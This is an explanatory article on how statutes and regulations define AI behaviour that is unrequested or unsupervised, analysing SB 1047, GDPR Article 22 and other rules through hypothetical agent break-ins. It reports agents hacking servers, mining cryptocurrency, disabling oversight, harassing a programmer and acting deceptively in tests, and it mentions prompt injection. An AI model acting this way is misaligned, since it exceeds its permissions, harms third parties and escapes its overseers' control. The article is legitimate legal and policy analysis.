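# Laws on AI systems that act without a user's request or close human oversight

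## What it means for an AI system to act without being asked

Several recent laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) single out harm that an AI system does on its own, rather than harm that a person does with its help. American states have enacted some of them, and members of the US Congress have proposed others. The subject began to draw wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that a system it was testing had broken into another company's servers. Its rival Anthropic then reported that its own models had got into three other organisations (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Whether a law covers such an event can depend on a few words in its definitions, which are hard to interpret without knowing what the systems are and who makes and runs them.

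### Agents, models, developers and users

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer, using patterns learned from large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The models that qualify change over time, so statutes usually define the term by the computing power or money spent on training. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the person or organisation that gives it a task is the user. Sometimes there is no outside user, because developers also run their models inside the company for testing, further training or everyday work. This is usually called internal use.

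A chatbot gives its answer to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent takes the action itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of a journey from Paris to London, where a chatbot names the best train and an agent buys the ticket. To do that, the agent needs tools, which are other software it can operate, such as a web browser or a payment account. It also has to work through many steps with little or no human input between them. The traveller sets the goal and receives the ticket, but may never look at the intermediate steps.

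People disagree about anything more specific than this rough description. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard definition of "agent" and notes that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A lawyer could base an argument on this seemingly small difference, because OpenAI's wording presupposes someone on whose behalf the system works. Anthropic's wording concerns who chooses the means, so it would also cover an agent running overnight in a training exercise with no customer involved.

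An agent can also receive instructions from more than one source. The user types a request. The developer has usually written standing instructions, which apply to every task and may forbid things the user wants. Outsiders can insert instructions as well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which someone hides commands in a website or database, and an agent that reads them acts against its user's intentions. A legal drafter who uses the word "requested" therefore has to specify whose requests count.

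### One break-in, four versions

Suppose a retail chain's agent breaks into a wholesaler's computers and copies its price list. The legal position depends a good deal on how this came about, even though the wholesaler suffers the same intrusion in every case.

In the *ordered break-in*, a manager at the chain tells the agent to break into the wholesaler's system and take the list, which is human-directed misuse. Krook cites a larger, real campaign that Anthropic identified in November 2025. Chinese hackers had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a small number of cases.

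In the *shortcut break-in*, the manager makes a lawful request for a comparison of wholesale prices. Some of the prices require a login, and the agent gets past it to finish the job. Krook imagines a user who says "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find a working pyramid scheme.

In the *userless break-in*, the retail chain drops out of the story. The developer is training the model, no customer has set a task, and the agent gets into the wholesaler's computers during an exercise that did not call for it. Krook reports that an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba hacked a server during training in order to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers wrote that its actions were "not requested by the task prompts" and that the task did not require them. (OpenAI's 2026 breach combines this version with the shortcut, since the system was after information for a task it had received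 in testing.)

In the *watched break-in*, the manager again asks only for a price comparison. This time an employee is watching the agent's activity on screen, sees it get past the login and lets it continue.

| Version | Did anyone ask for the intrusion? | Was anyone watching? | Who might have a guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Yes, the manager | Perhaps not | The manager |
| Shortcut | No, only for a lawful report | No | Nobody, unless someone knew of the risk and took it |
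| Userless | No, and there was no user | Perhaps the developer's staff | Nobody, unless someone at the developer knew of the risk and took it |
| Watched | No, only for a lawful report | Yes, an employee | Perhaps the employee |

### "Not requested" and "not supervised"

Whether conduct was requested and whether it was closely supervised are separate questions, as the two middle columns of the table show. The hackers of 2025 requested their intrusions but left Claude to do most of the work with little supervision. In the watched break-in, an employee watches the system do something nobody asked for. A law limited to poorly supervised conduct would cover some plain misuse, including the hackers' intrusions, but would miss the watched break-in. If the law instead covered only unrequested conduct, it would reach the watched break-in and leave the hackers to other statutes.

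Definitions of autonomy often combine acting without a request and acting without close oversight. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes autonomy as the ability to complete objectives "with limited or no human input, control or oversight". Input includes what the user asks for at the start, while oversight is what people do once the system is running. Combining them does no harm in a discussion paper, but if a statute used this wording, the outcome of a case could depend on any one of the three terms.

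Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". Agents therefore normally work with little supervision, whether they are booking trains or breaking into computers, so a lack of supervision is weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

Acting without being asked also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents on five levels by the user's role. At level two the user is a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. At level four the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. At level five the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. The framework lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for level four. An employee who has clicked "yes" two hundred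 times in a morning supervises the next step in name only. If a law uses wording such as "no meaningful oversight", a court has to decide whether that supervision counts as meaningful.

A request can be so broad that it is unclear which actions it covers. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. Nobody had specifically asked for that step, but the instruction arguably covered it. Similarly, if a manager tells an agent to get a wholesaler's prices and not to take no for an answer, and the agent breaks in to get them, reasonable people could disagree over whether the break-in was part of the request. Krook raises another mixed case, in which a user orders one crime and the agent commits an unrelated one. Krook thinks a user who neither intended nor foresaw the unrelated crime is not liable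 for it, even though the agent would not have acted without the prompt.

### Misuse, malfunction and unrequested behaviour

Researchers who study AI risk tend to classify these events differently. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where someone intentionally uses a system to cause harm, from malfunction, where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. The ordered break-in is malicious use. If the other versions belong in either category, it is malfunction, but they don't fit it well. Malfunction also includes failures of competence, such as an agent that invents a price or stops halfway. In the shortcut break-in, the agent gives the manager an accurate price comparison on time, and the problem is how it got the comparison.

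Unrequested behaviour is action that no user asked for, including harmful steps that an agent chose to finish a legitimate task. The term does not specify a cause. The cause may be misalignment, which is a propensity to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, but there are other possibilities. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes misunderstandings of what the user wanted and hidden instructions from outsiders among the causes of agent incidents.

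Loss of control also requires much more than unrequested behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase only for scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A break-in that the developer can end by switching the agent off falls well short of that definition. Some legal texts use the phrase in other senses or leave it undefined.

### What a drafter has to settle

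A legislator could avoid all this sorting. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident by its outcome: an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, damage to property or certain other harms. Under that definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote, it makes no difference which of the four break-ins took place. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has five matters to decide:

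1. **What did anyone ask for?** A *request test* turns on whether the behaviour was something a user had requested.
2. **Who was watching?** A *supervision test* turns on how much human oversight there was while the system acted, in wording such as "limited" or "no meaningful".
3. **What did the system do?** A law can name particular acts, or it can use a *crime-if-human test*, which covers conduct that would be a crime had a person done it.
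4. **How bad must the harm be**, and must it have happened yet?
5. **What duty follows:** to prevent the event, to plan for it, to report it or to pay for it?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) finds the crime-if-human wording in several American state bills. The wording describes something similar to what the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch call a "hard AI crime". *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) defines that term as an act by an autonomous algorithm that would be criminal if a human performed it with the necessary state of mind, as opposed to a crime in which someone merely uses the AI as a tool.

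The test lets a drafter cover all of criminal law without listing each offence, but its results vary because criminal law differs between countries. Krook mentions an agent that might post disinformation to boost its user's social media account. Disinformation is a crime in Greece, so the agent would meet the test there but could fail it in a country with no such offence. Krook also describes an agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. That is harmful enough to warrant a rule, but it is far from clear that a person who did the same would have committed a crime. Most crimes also require a particular state of mind, so somebody has to decide what the hypothetical person was thinking.

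*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, show why it matters whether a law covers near misses. Scientific American reported that across 122 runs with seven models, the institute identified 19 actions outside the intended scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most striking sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person, the maintainer of a software project, without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer rejected the agent's code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone came to harm. A law that applies only to death or heavy financial loss would not cover this case, even though knowing about it would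 help a regulator learn how agents behave. The figures are a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use, since the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of a single model.

The choice of duty affects all the other choices. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding companies accountable. A company that expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident. A broad definition that includes near misses may work well for confidential reporting but poorly for penalties, because companies need to know in advance what they can be penalized for.

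### Why ordinary law finds the case awkward

Breaking into computers is already a crime, but special definitions are still necessary for AI systems. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Criminal law in general also depends on a person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that has influenced many American states, generally requires that a person acted "purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently". O'Keefe and colleagues, who quote it, observe that the law's commands currently apply only to human beings; even an animal, which can act, cannot violate them. A model is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it, and a prosecutor has to find a human or a company with the required state of mind.

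Intent is easy to find in the ordered break-in, because the manager meant it to happen. In the shortcut break-in, Krook finds no criminal intent in anyone. The user wanted something lawful, the developer built the agent without criminal intent, and the agent has no mind that the law recognises. This analysis is slightly incomplete, because recklessness is also a guilty state of mind. The Law Commission gives an example in which a company lets an AI system write to investors unchecked, and the system makes false statements because they bring in more agreements. The company did not know about them. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is difficult if the risk had seemed remote.

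Break-ins by AI agents seem more plausible after the disclosures of 2026. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer whom Tucker interviewed, drew a comparison to a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage, though he hesitated to equate the models with tigers. Some legal experts in Tucker's account still expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

In the watched break-in, at least one person knew what was happening. Criminal law seldom punishes people for standing by, so much would depend on whether the employee had a duty to step in. A loose precedent is the 2018 death of a pedestrian involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the case as a warning that the nearest human can be blamed regardless of how much control that person had over the machine.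 If so, assigning an employee to watch the system may change who gets charged without making the break-in any less likely.

*A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses the phrase "liability gap" for cases where it is hard to trace blame to a user, owner or programmer. The Law Commission is more cautious about how large the gap is. Autonomy does not always create such gaps, though it can, and much harm between humans also has no guilty party. Rules on compensation, which often require no intent, may also cover cases that criminal law does not. In the United States, Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a debate over whether to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal hacking statute), the Federal Trade Commission's regulations or new legislation, and finds no clear-cut answer under existing law. O'Keefe and colleagues would go further by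 placing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them any rights. The state laws enacted so far instead put duties on the developer, which is a legal person and can be fined.

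## Earlier legal tests for machines acting without human review

Lawmakers dealt with unsupervised machines long before frontier models existed. In the 1990s, computers were placing orders with other computers without anyone reading each order first. Lenders also let software score loan applicants, and armed forces acquired weapons that could pick a target after launch. The rules in all three fields include some form of supervision test, but the tests measure different things, and only some treat a lack of supervision as a problem.

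### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

Contract law once had a problem much like the one criminal law now has with AI break-ins. A contract requires agreement, and if two computers settle the terms on their own, it is unclear who agreed. Most American states answered this question by enacting the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws.

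The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". Even simple software would qualify, such as a program that reorders bolts when stock runs low. The Act also applies when only one side of a deal is automated. In the drafters' example, a customer orders books from a website and the shop's machine takes and confirms the order.

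Two provisions bind the person who uses such a program. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. If a company's computer issues a purchase order by itself, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts the same rule as state law.

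A company can't escape the contract because no human intended that deal. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Criminal law has no such general rule, so someone who starts a program doesn't thereby intend every crime it might commit.

The comments assume that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, working within preset programming. The drafters thought it conceivable that agents would one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and devising new instructions for themselves, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The comment does not settle whether a user would still have to honour a bargain that such a program made in a way nobody foresaw.

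Section 10 offers some relief for errors, mostly to humans who deal with machines. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel the order if the seller's electronic agent gave no chance to correct it. The buyer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. If the agent itself makes the error, the general law of mistake usually applies. Suppose the retail chain's agent, asked only to compare wholesale prices, ordered ten thousand kettles. The wholesaler would have a strong argument that the chain had placed the order. The chain would need grounds to cancel under its contract or the law of mistake, and showing that nobody had requested any kettles would not be enough.

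The Act doesn't apply to the break-ins, because it covers only dealings between people in business, commercial or governmental affairs and excludes one-sided acts. Its purpose also differs from that of the recent AI laws. The drafters singled out transactions without human review to make them valid, because they wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

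Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

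The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a human. An employee could press a button at the end of the process, or one firm could do the calculation and leave the formal decision to another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies information about people's creditworthiness. It calculates a score for how likely someone is to do something, such as repay a loan, by comparing that person with others who share certain characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors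 and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found all of them met:

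- **A decision.** The court read this word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- **Solely automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the court treated that as sufficient.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases.

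The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and OQ could not demand from it the explanation that the GDPR entitles people to when they face automated decisions. The bank might owe her that explanation but generally could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. To avoid this gap, the court treated the scoring itself as prohibited unless an exception applied. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

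The CJEU treated the scoring itself as the decision because the score largely determined the outcome. It did not examine what bank employees did with the scores, and it did not hold that an employee who follows a score is legally irrelevant. If a bank often departed from the scores, they would no longer play what the court called a "determining role", and Article 22 might not apply to SCHUFA. How often humans overrule the machine is therefore important evidence, but a low rate is ambiguous, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also rarely overrule it.

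### When a human reviewer counts

EU data protection authorities take the view that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the authorities still consider the decision solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

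Britain, which kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, has put a similar reading into statute. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. Solely automated decisions now face milder rules. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Britain's data regulator, the ICO, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

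The most detailed account of "meaningful" is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a piece of draft guidance on automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

1. assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence that outcome;
3. have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
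5. take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

A human has to be meaningfully involved in every decision before the company applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough because they miss some decisions. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens before any particular decision, and neither does merely typing in the data. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the records before issuing a warning. The ICO does not consider a human meaningfully involved when a bank's software sets credit limits and someone looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result.

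By these criteria, an employee who clicks "yes" two hundred times in a morning probably provides no meaningful involvement. The employee may have the authority to click "no", but that meets only part of the standard, because someone who has not looked at the reasons for an output, or would not understand them, has no basis for disagreeing with it. In the watched break-in, the employee might understand exactly what the agent is doing but still fall short of the standard because they have no authority to stop it.

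California's privacy regulations set a similar standard. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to make or change the decision. When a commenter objected to their breadth, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that the rules addressed a higher-risk use of the technology, "one without human involvement".

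The British statute sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could have rejected a recommendation but approved it unread, the decision would arguably not count as entirely automated. The ICO's criteria for ordinary companies, by contrast, require someone to use that opportunity each time.

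The stricter reading is hard to apply consistently, and a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the five criteria may change. A company's basic responsibility doesn't depend on them. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that companies must protect personal data even when their AI systems act autonomously.

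### Weapons that need no further intervention

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the department but is not a statute. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 version said "human operator". Dropping "human" seems to have changed little, because the new directive defines an operator as a person.

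Because the definition uses the word "can", a weapon qualifies because of what it is able to do, even if it has never fired without a human's approval. The definition also expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, so a weapon still counts as autonomous under the directive when a person is watching and can step in to stop an attack.

A choice that the operator makes before launch can change the classification. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Some homing missiles qualify even though nobody guides them after firing. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but selecting a model of tank is not specific enough. This makes the directive's test close to a request test, because it depends on how precisely a human specified what the machine should attack. Telling an AI agent to "make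 me lots of money" is much more like selecting a model of tank than selecting a formation.

The definition determines which weapons need special approval. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt, including those that strike incoming objects to defend staffed bases against sudden attacks. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, and Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit such waivers. Weapons in every category must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive does not define.

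The directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so none of this would apply to an AI agent that broke into computers, even if the military ran it.

### The same human act, counted differently

| Rule | What it measures | When the human's act must come | Consequence if the human's part is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Whether an individual reviews the transaction | During the transaction, in the ordinary course | The contract can still bind the program's user |
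| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a human has real influence on a decision about a person | Before the decision takes effect | Prohibition, with exceptions and safeguards |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether a weapon can attack without further intervention | After activation, unless an operator has already selected the specific target | Senior review, with exceptions |

The rules disagree most sharply about the legal effect of what people do before the machine starts. Programming a computer and putting it to use supplies the intention needed for a contract, but under the ICO's guidance, designing a system does not count as human involvement. Both positions are reasonable because the rules serve different purposes. The contract rule identifies who must bear the consequences of a deal, and the company that set up the program is an obvious candidate. The data protection rule is meant to give a loan applicant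 someone who can notice a mistake in her case, which a designer who finished work before she applied cannot do.

Courts will face a similar choice with the phrase "no meaningful human oversight" in state laws on frontier models. They could borrow the criteria from data protection law, under which an employee who approved an agent's steps without reading them would probably not count as oversight. But those criteria concern separate decisions about people, each of which can wait for a reviewer. An AI agent may take thousands of small, mostly harmless steps in an hour. If a trained human had to assess every one, almost no agent would count as having meaningful oversight.

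## California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and behaviour no user requested

Both the request test and the supervision test entered American debate on frontier models through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047. The Legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. An encyclopedia article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists the votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate.

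State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill for models larger than any that existed at the time. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. According to JD Supra (2024), a legal publisher, no model at the time met the threshold for computing operations. The bill also covered companies that retrained a covered model on a large enough scale, at a cost above $10 million.

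### Two clauses with different tests

The bill dealt with autonomy in two of its definitions. One of them, the harm clause, is part of the definition of "critical harm", the kind of disaster that developers had to guard against. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The harm clause added mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model's conduct, if that conduct met two conditions:

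- The model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The conduct results in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, and would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human committed it. The crime has to be one that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts.

A catch-all extended the definition to other grave harms of comparable severity.

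The harm clause tests whether humans were supervising the model and whether its conduct would be a crime if a human did it, regardless of whether anyone requested the conduct. If a manager told a model to ruin a competitor and then left it alone for a week, the clause would apply just as if nobody had given the order.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident". One kind of incident involved a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", whether or not the behaviour was criminal. The definition covered an event only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The other kinds of incident were the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

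Copying a price list does far too little damage to be a critical harm, so the four break-ins can show the difference only if the damage is larger. Suppose the retail chain's agent also wrecks the wholesaler's systems, causing more than $500 million in losses.

- **Ordered break-in.** The harm clause covers it if nobody was supervising closely. The request test fails, because the manager asked for it.
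- **Shortcut break-in.** Both clauses cover it, unless the manager's request was broad enough to include the intrusion.
- **Userless break-in.** The harm clause covers it if the developer's staff were paying little attention. The incident clause is harder to apply because the bill does not define "user". If the staff who set up the exercise are not users, then everything the agent does in training is unrequested, and only the requirement of increased risk keeps the clause within bounds.
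- **Watched break-in.** The incident clause probably covers it, although the developer could argue that a system under observation was not acting "autonomously". The harm clause is uncertain too. The employee supplied oversight but no intervention, and the clause joins those words with "or".

The requirement that an incident increase risk raises another difficulty. Suppose an agent gets past a login without being asked and does nothing further. This is alarming, but the model was just as dangerous the day before. On a strict reading, the event revealed a risk without increasing it, so the developer would not have to report it. A regulator could reply that an agent inside another company's network increases the risk for as long as it stays there.

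### How the wording changed

Wiener introduced the original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February. The incident clause first changed in the 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A larger rewrite of both clauses followed in June, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out those changes word by word.

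| Version | Incident clause | Harm clause |
|---|---|---|
| February | A "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user requested | $500 million of damage by a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it |
| April | Adds that the behaviour must materially increase the risk of someone using a hazardous capability | Same as February |
| June committee text | Any unrequested behaviour, if the incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from autonomous conduct that would be a "serious or violent felony" by a human "with the requisite mental state" |
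| August, as passed | Same test as June | Replaces "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the felony wording with crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence |

The February incident clause did not require a link to catastrophe. It could have covered an agent that spent a day harassing a programmer, since that behaviour is sustained, arguably unsafe and unrequested. By June, the clause no longer included the words "sustained" and "unsafe". A single act could now qualify, but only if it increased the risk of a critical harm, which the harassment would not.

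The harm clause was originally part of the definition of "hazardous capabilities", which early versions of the bill described as a model's capability "to be used to enable" certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. This wording was better suited to misuse, where a person uses the model as a dangerous tool. The Assembly committee pointed out that a robot that went around stabbing people might fall outside the definition, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee's amendments referred instead to harms "caused or enabled by" a model, and limited the exemption to information that was already publicly accessible.

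The February version recognised in one place that a model might act for itself. It barred developers from training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The rule on releasing a finished model mentioned only what an individual might do, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The June text removed this discrepancy by making the test whether the model could "cause or enable" a critical harm, whoever was behind it.

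The phrase "limited human oversight" was added to the bill after the June text, with little public explanation. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and went through the other changes in detail in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, but he does not mention this one. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the August version, still refers to a model that "autonomously engages in conduct" that would be a crime if a human did it. Supporters seem to have thought the new phrase meant the same as "autonomously".

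The two are not quite equivalent. According to JD Supra, the oversight condition made the harm standard harder to meet, which is true compared with having no condition. Compared with the earlier drafts, though, "limited" probably makes the standard easier to meet, because a model can be under some supervision and still satisfy it. If a person approves an agent's actions without reading them, that might defeat a claim that the agent acted autonomously, but it is plainly limited supervision.

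### How the crime-if-human test works

To apply the test in the final text, a court or a developer would go through five steps:

1. Identify what the model did.
2. Imagine a person doing the same thing.
3. Look for a matching crime in California's Penal Code. The state keeps some offences elsewhere, including those in its securities laws, and they would not count.
4. Check that the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This excludes offences that a person can commit through ordinary carelessness or without any fault.
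5. Check that the conduct led to death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property, on the scale the bill requires.

The fourth step is the difficult one because it is far from clear that a model has intent or can be reckless. The word "requires" describes the offence, but the clause doesn't specify whether anything in the model's behaviour must meet that requirement.

Suppose an agent tidying the wholesaler's records deletes the only copy of a vital database after mistaking it for a duplicate. A person who made the same honest mistake would generally have committed no crime. But if the test lets the court assume that the imaginary person had a guilty mind, the deletion becomes criminal damage, and so does almost any destructive accident. The June draft suggested this reading by specifying a human "with the requisite mental state".

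Alternatively, the court could look for behaviour by the agent that resembles intent, since courts already infer people's intentions from their actions. If an agent disabled the backups first, or altered the logs afterwards, a court would have evidence that the deletion was not an accident. This reading excludes accidents, but it requires some theory of what counts as intent in a machine. The final text dropped the phrase about the requisite mental state, which slightly favours this second reading, but the bill was vetoed, so no court had to choose between the two.

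The choice matters less than it might seem, because the test only classifies an event as the kind of harm that developers must take care to prevent. A developer's liability would then depend on how careful it had been. The first reading seems more workable for that purpose, because a company planning for a disaster that hasn't happened can estimate whether its model might destroy a database, but can hardly predict whether a court would later find that the model meant to.

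The June draft's phrase "serious or violent felony" would have excluded most computer crime, since California's lists of those felonies mainly cover offences such as murder, robbery and arson. The bill covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately, without any supervision test. The final wording is broader but does not list acting "knowingly", which the Model Penal Code treats as a separate state of mind. A court would probably include it anyway, because someone who knowingly does harm is at least reckless.

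### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write and follow a safety protocol and meet the bill's central duty, which was to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care, the usual standard in American injury law, means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" instead. Calvin explains that the August amendments changed this because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm.

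The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping a model's training and every copy under their control. They had to consider whether switching a model off might disrupt critical infrastructure. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that a shutdown duty would prevent companies from releasing models openly, since they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* replies that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. This limit answers the objection but weakens the duty where a shutdown might matter most. If an agent copied itself to an outside server, the developer would have to report the escape of its weights but might be unable to shut down the copy.

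The bill required a developer, before putting a model to use, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and take reasonable care that the model's actions could be traced to the model. It also prohibited any use or release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, which is when the break-in that no user requested takes place. The duties that applied before training and the duty to report would still have covered the break-in.

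From 2026 the developer would have needed an independent audit every year. It would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. JD Supra called the deadline burdensome but expected unrequested behaviour to cause few reports, reasoning that developers should design models to avoid it. The UK AI Security Institute's tests now make that expectation look optimistic, though few of the out-of-scope actions in those tests would obviously have increased the risk of a critical harm.

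Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. They would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, so a developer that concealed a harmless near miss would probably have avoided a fine.

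Brookings reports that Anthropic asked for this limit, and describes it as preventing the attorney general from suing at all before harm was imminent. The final text is slightly less restrictive, because it lists court orders as a separate remedy without that condition. But as Calvin notes, California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### Why the bill included autonomy

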